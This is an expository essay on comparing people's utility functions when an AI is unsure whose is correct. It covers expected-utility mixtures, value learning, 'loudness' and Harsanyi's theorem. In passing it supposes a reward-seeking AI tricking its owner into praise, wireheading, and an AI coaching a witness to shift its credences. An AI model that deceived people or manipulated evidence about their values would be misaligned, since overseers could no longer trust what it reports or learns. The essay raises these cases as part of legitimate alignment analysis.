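# Comparing People's Utility Functions: How an AI Should Choose When It Does Not Know Whose Is Correct

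## What a utility function measures and what it leaves out

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent one person's preferences. The more she prefers an outcome, the higher its number. Economists and philosophers use these functions to describe how people choose, especially when the results of a choice are uncertain. Much of the arithmetic that is meaningful within one person's function is not meaningful across two people's. The problem of interpersonal comparison of utility is what could justify a statement such as "this matters more to her than to him", and welfare economists have argued about it since the 1930s. An artificial intelligence (AI) faces the same problem when it has to act on somebody's preferences and is unsure whose, because the obvious way to hedge between two people is to add up their numbers.

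Suppose an AI must decide what to do with a plot of land. Ana and Ben disagree about it, and the AI should follow the utility function of whoever is right, but it does not know who that is. It assigns a probability, called its credence, of 0.55 to Ana's utility function being correct and 0.45 to Ben's.

| Option | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed use | 4 | 7 |
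| Park | 0 | 10 |
| *Extra option:* leave vacant | 0 | 6 |
| *Extra option:* warehouse | −10 | 3 |

The AI usually has only the first three options. Some versions of the story also include the vacant plot and the warehouse, which are both worse than mixed use for both Ana and Ben. They matter because, under some methods of choosing, adding a bad option changes which of the good ones is chosen.

### Where the numbers come from

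On the weakest reading, Ana's column is just a ranking of housing first, mixed use second and the park third. Economists call a utility function ordinal if only the order of its numbers carries information, so 10, 9, 0 would represent her ranking as well as 10, 4, 0. But order alone is not enough to evaluate a gamble. A coin toss between housing and the park averages 5, which is higher than mixed use if mixed use is 4 and lower if it is 9, although the ranking is the same in both cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with two pairs of prizes, where changing the number for the top prize from 5 to 10 reverses which pair has the higher average.

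A cardinal utility function also records how far apart the outcomes are. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring those distances by asking people about lotteries, which are gambles that give each of several outcomes with a stated probability. For example, we can set Ana's favourite of the three outcomes, housing, at 10 and her least favourite, the park, at 0, and offer her a choice between mixed use for certain and a lottery that gives housing with probability p and the park otherwise. She takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and mixed use when p is close to 0. She is indifferent when p is 0.4, so mixed use gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4.

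That is all the 4 means. Ben's 7 likewise means that he is indifferent between mixed use and a 70% chance of the park with a 30% chance of housing. So Ana would rather toss a coin between the park and housing than accept mixed use, while Ben would rather have mixed use. The −10 for the warehouse means that Ana finds the park exactly as good as an even gamble between housing and a warehouse. The procedure does not measure pleasure or depth of feeling.

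The averaging step needs a defence, since it is not obvious that a sensible person must value a gamble at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave one by starting from the preferences themselves, on which they placed four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C.
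- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B. (This guarantees that Ana has an indifference point at all.)
- Independence: if she ranks A at least as high as B, she keeps that order when each comes combined with the same chance of the same third thing.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that a person's preferences over lotteries meet these conditions if and only if some utility function u exists such that she ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery L that gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on,

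EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ),

and she ranks L at least as high as another lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

The proof works by substitution. Take a lottery that gives Ana mixed use or the park with equal chances. She is indifferent between mixed use and a 40% chance of housing with a 60% chance of the park. By independence, she is also indifferent between the original lottery and a 20% chance of housing with an 80% chance of the park. Its value on her scale is 2, the average of 4 for mixed use and 0 for the park. Every lottery over the three options can be reduced in this way to a lottery between her best and worst outcomes, and she prefers whichever gives the higher chance of the best.

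Real people do not always meet the conditions. In the early 1950s, the economist Maurice Allais devised a case in which one of a hundred tickets is drawn to decide the prize. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many of them also prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400 when all the remaining tickets pay nothing. In each pair, 66 tickets pay the same under both options, and the two pairs are identical without those tickets, so having both preferences violates independence. Someone with both preferences has no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, and an AI that fits one to her choices will get some of them wrong. We assume that Ana and Ben meet the conditions.

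Even for someone who meets all of them, the theorem leaves two things open. Multiply each of Ana's numbers by 3 and add 5, so that housing, mixed use and the park stand at 35, 17 and 5. Because the probabilities in a lottery sum to one, each expected utility EU turns into 3·EU + 5, and whichever lottery had the higher figure still has it. The same goes for any

u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than 0.

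Mathematicians call this a positive affine transformation. Any other change to the numbers would misrepresent Ana's preferences. Once two of the outcomes have numbers, her indifference points determine the rest. Mixed use must lie 40% of the way up from the park to housing, and 17 is 40% of the way from 5 to 35. Only the zero (the constant b) and the size of the unit (the multiplier a) remain free to choose.

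Celsius and Fahrenheit differ only in their zero point and the size of their unit, and anyone can compare them by putting both thermometers in the same boiling water, where one reads 100 and the other 212. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote in 1957 that two people's utilities seem to lack any such "outside thing" for both to measure. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) opens with their remark and tries to supply such a thing.

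The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people with the same preferences over all options, including lotteries. The options range from living hell to a dream come true for one person, but only from bad to quite bad for the other. The same utility function represents both people, so it leaves out how good or bad the options are for each of them. Putting everyone's utilities on the same scale doesn't make them comparable, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) point out in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, where they confine all utilities to the same range. In the table above, Ana and Ben both have a 10 at the top of the three ordinary options and a 0 at the bottom, but nothing so far shows that Ana's 10 is as good for her as Ben's 10 is for him.

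### Levels and differences

A comparison between two people can concern levels or differences in utility. "Ana is better off with mixed use than Ben is with housing" compares levels. "Ana gains twice as much from a switch to housing as Ben loses by it" compares differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the second kind a unit comparison because it fixes the size of one person's unit in terms of the other's. In symbols, a level comparison has the form u_Ana(x) ≥ u_Ben(y), and a unit comparison gives the ratio of u_Ana(x) − u_Ana(y) to u_Ben(z) − u_Ben(w).

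Adding utilities requires only unit comparisons. Leave the credences aside and simply add the two columns: housing gets 10, mixed use 11 and the park 10. Now raise all of Ben's numbers by 100. The totals become 110, 111 and 110, and mixed use still leads by one. Option x beats option y in the sum when

[u_Ana(x) − u_Ana(y)] + [u_Ben(x) − u_Ben(y)] > 0,

and any constant added to Ben's function cancels inside his bracket. So nobody who adds utilities has to know whether Ben is, on the whole, better off than Ana. A multiplier does not cancel. Double Ana's numbers, which represents her preferences exactly as well as before, and the totals are 20 for housing, 15 for mixed use and 10 for the park. Housing now wins, although neither Ana nor Ben has changed their mind about anything.

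Other rules depend on levels instead. Maximin, a version of the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, ranks options by how well the worst-off person fares. If the numbers in the table were comparable as they stand, maximin would rank mixed use first, because its lower figure is 4, while the lower figure for both housing and the park is 0. Adding 100 to Ben's numbers leaves the ranking by sum unchanged, but it makes Ana the worse off under every option, so maximin then ranks housing first.

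Before the 1930s many economists compared people without much worry. A familiar argument for redistribution held that an extra pound matters less to a person the more pounds she has, so that moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one raises the total of utility. The British economist Lionel Robbins attacked the last step. The premise concerns how one person values successive pounds, and no observation of the two people's behaviour shows how the size of the rich one's loss compares with the size of the poor one's gain. Whoever draws the conclusion has added a value judgement, in Robbins's view, and economics as a science has no means of supplying it. The mood of the time favoured him: *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* connects the retreat to purely ordinal utility with the wider positivist movement in science and philosophy. Von Neumann and Morgenstern then gave economists back their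 cardinal numbers, but only one person at a time, so Robbins's objection survived the theorem intact. (John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen, among others, replied that people can make at least rough comparisons.)

From 1970 Sen broke up the all-or-nothing question of whether utilities are comparable. He asked which changes to a set of utility functions leave the information in them the same. If a change is harmless in this sense, a rule for ranking options must give the same ranking before and after it, and a comparison has meaning only if it survives every harmless change. Different answers yield different classes:

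| Assumption about utilities | Harmless changes | Meaningful comparisons between people | Rule it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, not comparable | Any increasing transformation, a separate one for each person | None | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Cardinal, not comparable | A multiplier and a constant, separate for each person | None | None that meets Arrow's conditions |
| Ordinal, levels comparable | One increasing transformation, the same for all | Levels | Maximin |
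| Cardinal, units comparable | The same multiplier for all, separate constants | Differences | Sum of utilities |
| Cardinal, fully comparable | The same multiplier and the same constant for all | Levels and differences | Maximin or the sum |
| Ratio scale, fully comparable | The same multiplier for all, no constant | Levels, differences, and whether someone is above or below zero | Also sums that give extra weight to the badly off |

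"Arrow's conditions" are the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem, which shows that no way of combining people's rankings of three or more options satisfies them all. Sen showed that the impossibility also holds in the second row. Knowing how strongly each person feels relative to her own other preferences does not help if nothing connects one person's scale with another's.

Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, Ana and Ben belong in the second row. An AI that adds their utilities treats them as if they belonged in the fourth. With two people, the AI needs only one more number to get from the second row to the fourth, the rate at which Ben's units exchange for Ana's. Sen's classification shows what an AI could do with that number but not how to find it. In 2004, Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond criticized the whole approach for taking these comparisons as given, and Caradonna and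 Raines present their work as an answer to that criticism.

### One correct person, or two who both count

A weighted sum of the form

w_Ana·u_Ana(x) + w_Ben·u_Ben(x)

fits two quite different situations. In the story of the plot, one person is correct and the AI does not know who. The weights 0.55 and 0.45 are probabilities, and if Ana's utility function is the correct one, Ben's should have no influence on what happens to the land. Change the story so that nobody is mistaken. Ana and Ben both have a claim on the plot and want different things, and the weights are shares of influence, perhaps because 55 households side with her and 45 with him. The arithmetic is identical.

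Berdoz and Wattenhofer write about a conflict of the second kind. They imagine an autonomous agent that sets tax rates and public spending for a whole society, and they count it as aligned if it always acts to maximise expected social welfare over time, with later welfare discounted. Social welfare combines the utilities of all the members, and no member's function is a hypothesis that might prove false. They require the combination to satisfy anonymity, among other conditions, which means that the social ranking stays the same if two people exchange utility functions. This is ordinary fairness between citizens, but applied to two hypotheses with credences 0.55 and 0.45, it would require the AI to ignore its evidence about which is true. The mathematical results of social choice theory therefore still apply to the uncertain AI, but the case for each condition has to be re-examined.

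If the AI is uncertain who is correct and then learns for certain that Ana is, it can drop Ben's utilities from the sum and no longer needs an exchange rate between the two scales. When both people count, no discovery about the land or its history removes Ben's preferences, so someone still has to weigh his loss against Ana's gain. Mixed use is then a compromise that gives each of them something, whereas under uncertainty it is a hedge known in advance to be second best, because housing is better if Ana is correct and the park is better if Ben is.

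The missing exchange rate matters in both situations until the doubt or conflict is resolved. If both people count, the AI needs the rate to compare one person's actual gain with the other's actual loss. If only one person's utility function is correct, the AI needs the rate to compare the loss from a wrong choice if that person is Ana with the loss if it is Ben, though only one of those losses can occur.

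## Maximising expected utility when the correct utility function is unknown

An AI that does not know whose utility function is correct can treat its own doubt as a lottery and value it by expected utility, as Ana values hers. It keeps a pool of candidate utility functions, holds a credence in each, and picks the option with the highest credence-weighted sum. Such a sum of utility functions is a mixture. For the plot of land it is

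total(x) = 0.55·u_Ana(x) + 0.45·u_Ben(x).

If we take the numbers in the table at face value, housing has an expected utility of 5.5, mixed use has 2.2 + 3.15 = 5.35, and the park has 4.5. The AI therefore builds housing, which scores 0.15 higher than mixed use.

### An agent that learns what to value

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) designed an agent around a sum like this one, as an alternative to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Dewey expected reinforcement learners to pursue goals that conflict with ours, because people do not ultimately want an AI to maximise a reward signal. His value learner starts with an unknown utility function and an account of what counts as evidence about it. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates the difference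 with an owner who keeps calling some of the AI's actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to care about hearing the word, and would then be willing to trick the owner into saying it. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something else it cares about, so tricking the owner would only make that evidence unreliable.

Dewey's agent acts in cycles. In each cycle it performs an action y and then observes something, and by the end of its life these add up to a complete history h. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the action y that maximises

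Σ_h P₁(h | history so far, y) · Σ_U P₂(U | h) · U(h).

The inner sum adds up the utilities that the functions U in the pool assign to one complete history, each weighted by the probability that U is correct given everything in that history. The outer sum averages the results over all the histories that might follow from the action. P₁ is therefore an ordinary forecast of events, and P₂ specifies what counts as evidence about values.

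Bostrom restated the rule in terms of possible worlds. The agent, with evidence E, chooses the y that maximises

Σ_w P(w | E, y) · Σ_U P(V(U) | w) · U(w).

Here w is a possible world and V(U) is the claim that U meets some "value criterion" V. Bostrom included this claim in the formula because a utility function is only an assignment of numbers, which is neither true nor false, so one can't have a credence in it. The claim might be that U describes a particular person's preferences, that it follows from an ethical theory, or that the AI's principal would have chosen it after careful thought. In the example, the two claims are that Ana's utility function is the correct one and that Ben's is. Each option leads to its outcome for certain, so the outer sum drops out and the only probabilities left are the credences of 0.55 and 0.45.

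*Value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Dewey's agent as having "a mutable value system". Bostrom would disagree, because in his account the AI's goal never changes. The AI always wants to do well according to the correct utility function, and learning changes only its beliefs about which function that is.

Those beliefs change by Bayes' rule. Suppose the AI began with even credences and then found an old planning letter in favour of housing. It would expect to find such a letter with probability 0.66 if Ana's utility function is correct and with probability 0.54 if Ben's is. Its new credence in Ana is

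(0.5 × 0.66) / (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.54) = 0.33 / 0.60 = 0.55.

An AI can learn about the correct utility function from evidence, as anyone would learn about the weather, but evidence about preferences usually does not reveal a utility function's scale. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a design where it does. (Wireheading means that an agent seizes control of its own reward signal.) A chess-playing agent does not know at first which positions have high utility, so it starts with a prior over a class of utility functions. When it receives reward r in position s, it rules out every function u for which u(s) is not r. The functions u and 2u predict different rewards, so a single nonzero reward can distinguish them. But they predict the same choices, so an AI that learns about Ana and Ben from their choices can learn the shape of each person's utility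 function but not its scale.

### Changing Ben's unit

In an endnote to the formula, Bostrom required the pool to contain only utility functions whose utilities the AI can compare and average. He conceded that this is problematic in general. The plot of land example shows how important this requirement is.

Multiply all of Ben's utilities by a positive number k, which leaves his preferences as they were. This k is the exchange rate, or how many of Ana's units one of Ben's counts for. The totals become:

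- housing: 5.5
- mixed use: 2.2 + 3.15k
- park: 4.5k

Housing ties with mixed use when 3.15k = 3.3, or k ≈ 1.05. Mixed use ties with the park when 1.35k = 2.2, or k ≈ 1.63. Housing therefore has the highest expected utility when k is below about 1.05, mixed use when k is between about 1.05 and 1.63, and the park when k is above about 1.63.

| k | Housing | Mixed use | Park | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
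| 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.78 | 2.25 | Housing |
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.35 | 4.5 | Housing |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 6.93 | 6.75 | Mixed use |
| 2 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9 | Park |

Each of the three options has the highest expected utility for some value of k. The AI first chose housing because it assumed that k = 1, and it assumed this only because somebody wrote both columns on a scale from 0 to 10. If that person had put Ben's favourite at 10.5 and his mixed use at 7.35, the AI would have chosen mixed use, although Ben's preferences would have been the same.

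More evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the AI's credence that Ana's utility function is correct rises to 0.99, the park still has the higher expected utility whenever k is above 132. Nothing in Ana's or Ben's preferences makes an exchange rate that high more absurd than a rate of 1, even if it sounds more absurd.

### Credence times scale

In *Loudness*, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) worked out exactly what this freedom consists of. They wrote the short note after a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. They asked how a very powerful AI should act when it has been instructed to do what humanity would want if humanity were smarter and had thought for longer, but the AI is unsure what that is.

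Their derivation splits each utility function into a size and a shape. The size is the distance between its lowest and highest values, and the shape is the same function squeezed or stretched to run from 0 to 1:

scale(u) = max(u) − min(u)

norm(u)(x) = [u(x) − min(u)] / scale(u).

Rearranged, this gives u(x) = scale(u)·norm(u)(x) + min(u). Put that into the AI's sum, writing P for credence:

total(x) = P_Ana·scale_Ana·norm_Ana(x) + P_Ben·scale_Ben·norm_Ben(x) + [P_Ana·min_Ana + P_Ben·min_Ben].

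The part in square brackets is the same for every option, so it cannot affect which one wins. In what is left, credence and scale appear only multiplied together. Dividing everything by the sum of the two products doesn't change the order of the options either, and it turns the products into weights that add up to one. Ben's weight is

L_Ben = P_Ben·scale_Ben / (P_Ana·scale_Ana + P_Ben·scale_Ben).

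Fallenstein and Stiennon call this weight the loudness of a hypothesis. Over the three ordinary options Ana's scale is 10 and Ben's is 10k, so

L_Ben = 0.45k / (0.55 + 0.45k).

At k = 1 Ben's loudness equals his credence, 0.45. At k = 2 it is 0.90/1.45, or about 0.62, so the AI acts as if it were 62% confident in Ben and used the table as it stands. It would act the same way with a credence of 0.5 in Ben and k at about 1.64, or with a credence of 0.1 and k at about 14.7. An observer who saw only what the AI did with the land could not tell these cases apart. The AI builds housing when Ben's loudness is below 0.46, chooses mixed use when it is between 0.46 and 0.57, and makes the park when it is above 0.57.

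Bostrom pictured a value learner as a barge pulled by several tugboats, one for each hypothesis about its values. He matched each tugboat's engine power to the probability of its hypothesis, but engine power has to correspond to loudness, because at k = 2 Ben's tugboat pulls harder than Ana's even though Ana is more likely to be right.

Evidence changes loudness just as it changes a probability. The ratio of Ben's loudness to Ana's is the ratio of the AI's credences in them multiplied by k, so a clue that is twice as likely if Ana is correct as if Ben is halves both ratios. With k = 2, such a clue lowers Ben's loudness from 0.62 to 0.45, and the AI switches from the park to housing. With k = 1, the AI would have chosen housing from the start. The choice of scale therefore also determines how much evidence the AI needs before it switches.

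Ben's weight of 0.62 is not a degree of belief, and it even depends on which outcomes the AI uses to measure the scales. If we count the warehouse, Ana's utilities run from −10 to 10, so her scale doubles to 20 and Ben's weight at k = 2 falls back to 0.45. The AI still chooses the park, because the normalised shape of Ana's function changes along with the weight. The weight is therefore meaningful only together with the normalisation used to calculate it.

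The zero points of the two scales are harmless only if the credences are the same whatever the AI does, because otherwise the part in square brackets does not cancel. Fallenstein and Stiennon assume that the credences are the same. The AI's actions may affect the outcome but not which preferences are correct. In Dewey's formula, whoever writes P₂ has to ensure this, because the AI's actions are part of the history on which P₂ is based. Suppose the AI could raise its credence in Ben by 0.1 by coaching a witness, and somebody had added 100 to all of Ben's utilities. The added constant alone would then make the coaching worth 10 points, nearly twice what housing is worth. A well-made P₂ would prevent this by giving a coached witness no weight.

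Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest choosing the loudnesses directly, because only the product of credence and scale matters. They consider the objection that a probability has a meaning that is lost in the product, and reply that we have intuitions about probabilities but much less clearly about scales. That seems right, but it doesn't help the programmer. She can defend a credence of 0.45 by pointing to the planning letter, but to defend a loudness of 0.62 she also needs a reason to set k at 2, which she still doesn't have.

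### Moral theories and other people's preferences

The AI could be uncertain about which moral theory is correct, instead of whose utility function is. Fallenstein and Stiennon think comparisons of strength are more likely to work in that case. They cite the philosopher William MacAskill, who argued in his 2014 doctoral thesis that our intuitions often give us grounds for an intertheoretic comparison, a statement of how much is at stake according to one moral theory compared with another. Fallenstein and Stiennon doubt that such grounds always exist.

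They consider the problem more serious when the AI is trying to learn another agent's preferences. Suppose the plot has a single owner, and the AI does not know whether her preferences are those in Ana's column or Ben's. The AI uses a utility function for her only because her choices satisfy the conditions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Enough choices between lotteries would reveal which column is hers. But no choice would show whether her preferences are twice as strong if the column is Ben's as they are if it is Ana's, because the theorem gives "twice as strong" no meaning across the two hypotheses. A moral theory may at least include claims about how much something matters, while a record of choices contains only an ordering of lotteries.

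This argument depends on the premise that the utility function only summarises behaviour. An AI that also knew how the owner would feel about each outcome could compare those feelings too. But that knowledge would have to come from outside the utility functions, and an AI that learns only from choices does not have it.

### Humans, chickens and two envelopes

The missing exchange rate is easy to overlook when the hypotheses seem to share a unit already. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering, gives an example in Reducing Suffering's *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, an essay on his website. Somebody thinks it equally likely that a chicken matters two-thirds as much as a human and that it matters one-tenth as much. The obvious move is to average the two figures, which makes a chicken worth 0.38 of a human. But we can just as well measure humans in chickens:

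| Unit | If a chicken counts 2/3 | If a chicken counts 1/10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human = 1 | chicken = 0.67 | chicken = 0.10 | chicken = 0.38 |
| Chicken = 1 | human = 1.5 | human = 10 | human = 5.75 |

If a human is worth 5.75 chickens, a chicken is worth 0.17 of a human, less than half of the first answer. Suppose an AI can spare either one human or four chickens the same pain. With the human as the unit, the four chickens are worth 1.53 and the human 1, so the AI helps the chickens. With the chicken as the unit, the same two hypotheses and credences make the human worth 5.75 and the chickens 4, so the AI helps the human.

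There is no upper limit on how much the choice of unit can change the comparison between a human and a chicken. For example, an AI might give equal credence to the hypothesis that the two matter equally and the hypothesis that the human matters a million times as much. The human's expected value is then about twice the chicken's if the human's value is fixed at one under both hypotheses, but about 500,000 times the chicken's if the chicken's value is fixed at one instead.

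The name comes from an older puzzle about money. One of two envelopes holds twice as much as the other, and you have picked one at random. If it holds x, the other seems equally likely to hold 2x or x/2, which averages 1.25x, so it seems you should swap. After swapping, you could use the same reasoning to justify swapping back. The mistake is that x stands for a different sum in each half of the average. If the smaller amount is s and the larger is 2s, a swap is equally likely to gain or lose s, so there is no reason to prefer either envelope.

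Tomasik argues that this solution applies to some questions about animals but not to others. Suppose the AI has a single standard of value, such as the number of neurons that fire each second in certain pleasure centres of the brain. It knows that a happy human scores 1, and it thinks two happy elephants together are equally likely to score 1/2 or 2. The elephants' expected score is 1.25, so it should create the elephants. If it starts with the elephants and considers switching to the human, it expects to lose 0.25, so it reaches the same conclusion. The AI is uncertain about a fact about elephants, and the number of firing neurons is a common measure under both hypotheses, like the money in the envelopes.

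Suppose instead that the AI doesn't know which utility function is correct. One function, f₁, gives a human 1 and two elephants 1/2. Another, f₂, gives a human 1 and two elephants 2. With equal credence in each, the expected value is again 1 for the human and 1.25 for the elephants. But 1000·f₁ ranks everything as f₁ does, and if the AI uses it instead, the human gets 500.5 and the elephants get 251, which reverses the ranking. This is the same problem as with k, and Tomasik calls it another form of the problem of interpersonal comparisons. In his earlier example, changing the unit from the human to the chicken multiplies one utility function by 1.5 and the other by 10, so what looks like only a choice of convenient unit changes k by a factor of nearly seven.

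Grant decisions have depended on the choice of unit. In 2018 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compared a view on which improving a chicken's life is worth 1% of improving a human's with a view on which it is worth nothing. If the two views are equally likely and the human is the unit, improving a chicken's life has an expected value of 0.5% of improving a human's. A grant that helps 300,000 chickens then beats one that helps 1,000 humans, but a grant that helps 100,000 chickens does not. If the chicken is the unit, a human is worth 100 on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so helping humans comes out ahead in nearly any comparison. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive but had no clear principle for choosing it.

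Giving the AI credences over k as well does not help. Suppose it thinks k is equally likely to be 2 or 1/2. The average is 1.25, and mixed use ranks first. But the value of Ana's unit in terms of Ben's is then equally likely to be 1/2 or 2, which also averages 1.25. If the AI multiplies Ana's column by 1.25 and leaves Ben's alone, housing gets 6.88, mixed use 5.9 and the park 4.5, so housing ranks first. (A geometric mean gives 1 in both cases, but expected utility theory provides no reason to use it.) The AI can average over k only after someone has decided whose unit to hold fixed across the two hypotheses.

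### Whether a natural unit helps

A common reply is that some units are less arbitrary than others, and one candidate is the experience of the person the AI works for. She knows directly how bad a headache is, and it would feel just as bad if she learned that her brain had fewer neurons than she thought, or that a different theory of consciousness was true. On this view, she has one standard, what pain is like for her, and is unsure how much of it a chicken feels. Her doubt is then about a fact rather than about which standard to use, so she can hold the human value constant and accept the 0.38. The human unit also avoids a technical problem. If there is any chance that chickens do not matter at all, the value of a human measured in chickens involves division by zero and has no finite average.

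The reply works for the case it describes, and it agrees with Tomasik's own treatment of a single utility function. But it covers less than it seems to, because people are also unsure how to compare different parts of their own good. Suppose she thinks that an hour of pain is equally likely to matter twice as much or half as much as the frustration of some firm wish. If the pain is the unit, the wish averages 1.25, and if the wish is the unit, the pain averages 1.25. Both are her own experiences, so the advice to use her own experience as the unit doesn't determine which to hold constant. An intelligent alien that followed the same advice would hold its own pain constant and could reach a different ranking from the same evidence.

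The value of k still depends on the unit if we choose one that looks more neutral, such as the amount of money someone would pay under each hypothesis. Suppose Ana would pay up to £100,000 to get housing instead of the park, and Ben would pay up to £200,000 to get the park instead of housing. If a pound counts the same for both, k is 2 and the park wins. But Ana might offer up to 1,000 hours of unpaid work and Ben only 500. If an hour counts the same for both, k is 1/2 and housing wins. Ben may have more money and less time than Ana, so Robbins's objection still applies.

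Even for one person, a pound can be worth different amounts under two hypotheses about what matters. Suppose £1,000 can spare either one human or 100 chickens from pain. Measured in humans, spending it on chickens does 67 units of good if a chicken counts two-thirds as much as a human and 10 units if it counts one-tenth, so money is worth more if chickens matter more. If we instead hold the value of the pound constant and treat the two hypotheses as equally likely, a human is worth 5.75 chickens, the same result as using the chicken as the unit.

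For the plot of land, the AI could use a day's headache for its user as the unit. Suppose the headache would lower Ana's utility by 1 and Ben's by 0.5, each on the scale in the table. Treating these losses as equal sets k at 2. The AI then makes the park, because Ben cares less about the headache than Ana does, relative to what each of them wants for the land. If Ben did not care about the headache at all, no value of k would make the two losses equal.

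## Whether an AI can choose without comparing people's utilities

If an AI's choices are coherent and never ignore a preference that Ana and Ben share, it acts as if it had set an exchange rate between their utilities, even though neither condition requires it to compare them explicitly. This follows from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

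Economists at the time held that social welfare should rise when somebody's utility rises and nobody's falls, and that anything beyond this was a matter of personal judgement. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that a few more assumptions narrow the choice to weighted sums. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the premises as follows:

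- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
- The chooser's preferences satisfy them too.
- The chooser respects the Pareto principle. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the chooser. If somebody prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the chooser prefers the first.

The chooser then has a utility function W of the form

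W(L) = a·u_Ana(L) + c·u_Ben(L) + d,

where a and c are positive.

The plot of land shows why. One lottery gives mixed use with probability 0.8 and leaves the plot vacant with probability 0.2. Another gives housing with probability 0.32 and the park with probability 0.68. Ana's expected utility is 3.2 in both and Ben's is 6.8 in both, so by the third premise the AI is indifferent. By the second premise the AI values each lottery at its average, so

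0.8·W(mixed use) + 0.2·W(vacant) = 0.32·W(housing) + 0.68·W(park).

Once the AI has numbers for the three ordinary options, this equation fixes its number for the vacant plot. Whatever those three numbers are, some a, c and d will fit them, since there are three unknowns. The AI's number for the vacant plot must then fit the same formula, because Ana's and Ben's utilities satisfy the same equation. A similar pair of lotteries fixes the AI's number for each other outcome.

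The weights could still be negative. But mixed use gives Ana 4 and Ben 7, while a 40% chance of housing and a 60% chance of the park gives Ana 4 and Ben 6. The AI must prefer mixed use, so c is positive. A 30% chance of housing and a 70% chance of the park gives Ana 3 and Ben 7. The AI must again prefer mixed use, so a is positive too.

Harsanyi later called the philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). The Pareto principle is indeed hard to reject for an AI that is unsure whose utility function is correct. Under this principle, the AI should prefer an option that is better if one person is correct and no worse if the other is.

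### An exchange rate that nobody chose

The theorem does not determine a and c. With credences of 0.55 and 0.45, a is 0.55 and c is 0.45k. If an AI with these credences satisfies the premises and picks mixed use, it acts as if k were between about 1.05 and 1.63, even if no one has compared Ana's utilities with Ben's.

The premises do prevent the AI from ever ranking mixed use last, because mixed use beats a lottery between the other two. They also require the AI to use the same rate in every decision. Suppose there are two identical plots, and Ana's and Ben's utilities add up across them. If the AI builds housing on one and a park on the other, each person gets 10. If it instead puts mixed use on the first plot and draws lots for the second, with a one-third chance of housing and a two-thirds chance of mixed use, Ana still expects 10 and Ben expects about 11.7. The first plan is worse because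 the AI used a low k when it chose housing and a high k when it chose the park. Any single k would have avoided the loss, so the example supports using one rate throughout but doesn't show which rate to use.

Harsanyi did not claim to have made comparisons unnecessary. He wrote in 1955 that value judgements could still influence the weights, except to the extent that comparisons of utility have an objective basis. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) also insists on a common unit. He tries to provide that unit in his other argument for utilitarianism, about an impartial observer who might turn out to be anybody. In the 1970s he proposed choosing each person's utility function so that all the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato object that nothing in the theorem justifies this. We can always make the weights equal by rescaling Ben's column, without changing any of the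 AI's choices, so equal weights are no evidence of fairness.

An AI can therefore avoid an implied exchange rate only by violating a premise. Some bargaining rules violate the second premise and can reach a compromise without a fixed k.

The first premise is false of many people, as their choices in Allais's gambles show. Harsanyi suggested using instead the preferences a person would have with perfect information, logic and care. That lets the theorem apply, but an AI cannot infer such preferences directly from what Ana and Ben choose.

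### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise in 1967. Suppose that mixed use is unavailable, that Ana and Ben both have a claim on the plot, and that a unit counts the same for each. Housing and the park both total 10, and a coin toss between them has an expected total of 10, so the AI is indifferent between tossing the coin and building housing. Diamond thought it should prefer the toss, because the toss gives both people a chance, whereas housing gives Ben none. But an AI violates independence if it is indifferent between housing and the park yet prefers a toss to either.

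Harsanyi replied in 1975 that whoever chooses for society should meet the ordinary standards of rationality. Amartya Sen answered that the example is about what those standards are. Harsanyi also appealed to a "great lottery of life". Before anyone knew who would be Ana and who would be Ben, he argued, each had an equal chance of being the lucky one, so the fair lottery has already taken place and a second one adds nothing. Simon Grant and colleagues countered in 2010 that a lottery over who one is need not follow the same rules as a lottery over what happens. Their objection seems right. In Mark Machina's example, a mother with one present and two children does not look irrational when she prefers to draw lots, and an imagined lottery before birth would hardly console the child who gets nothing.

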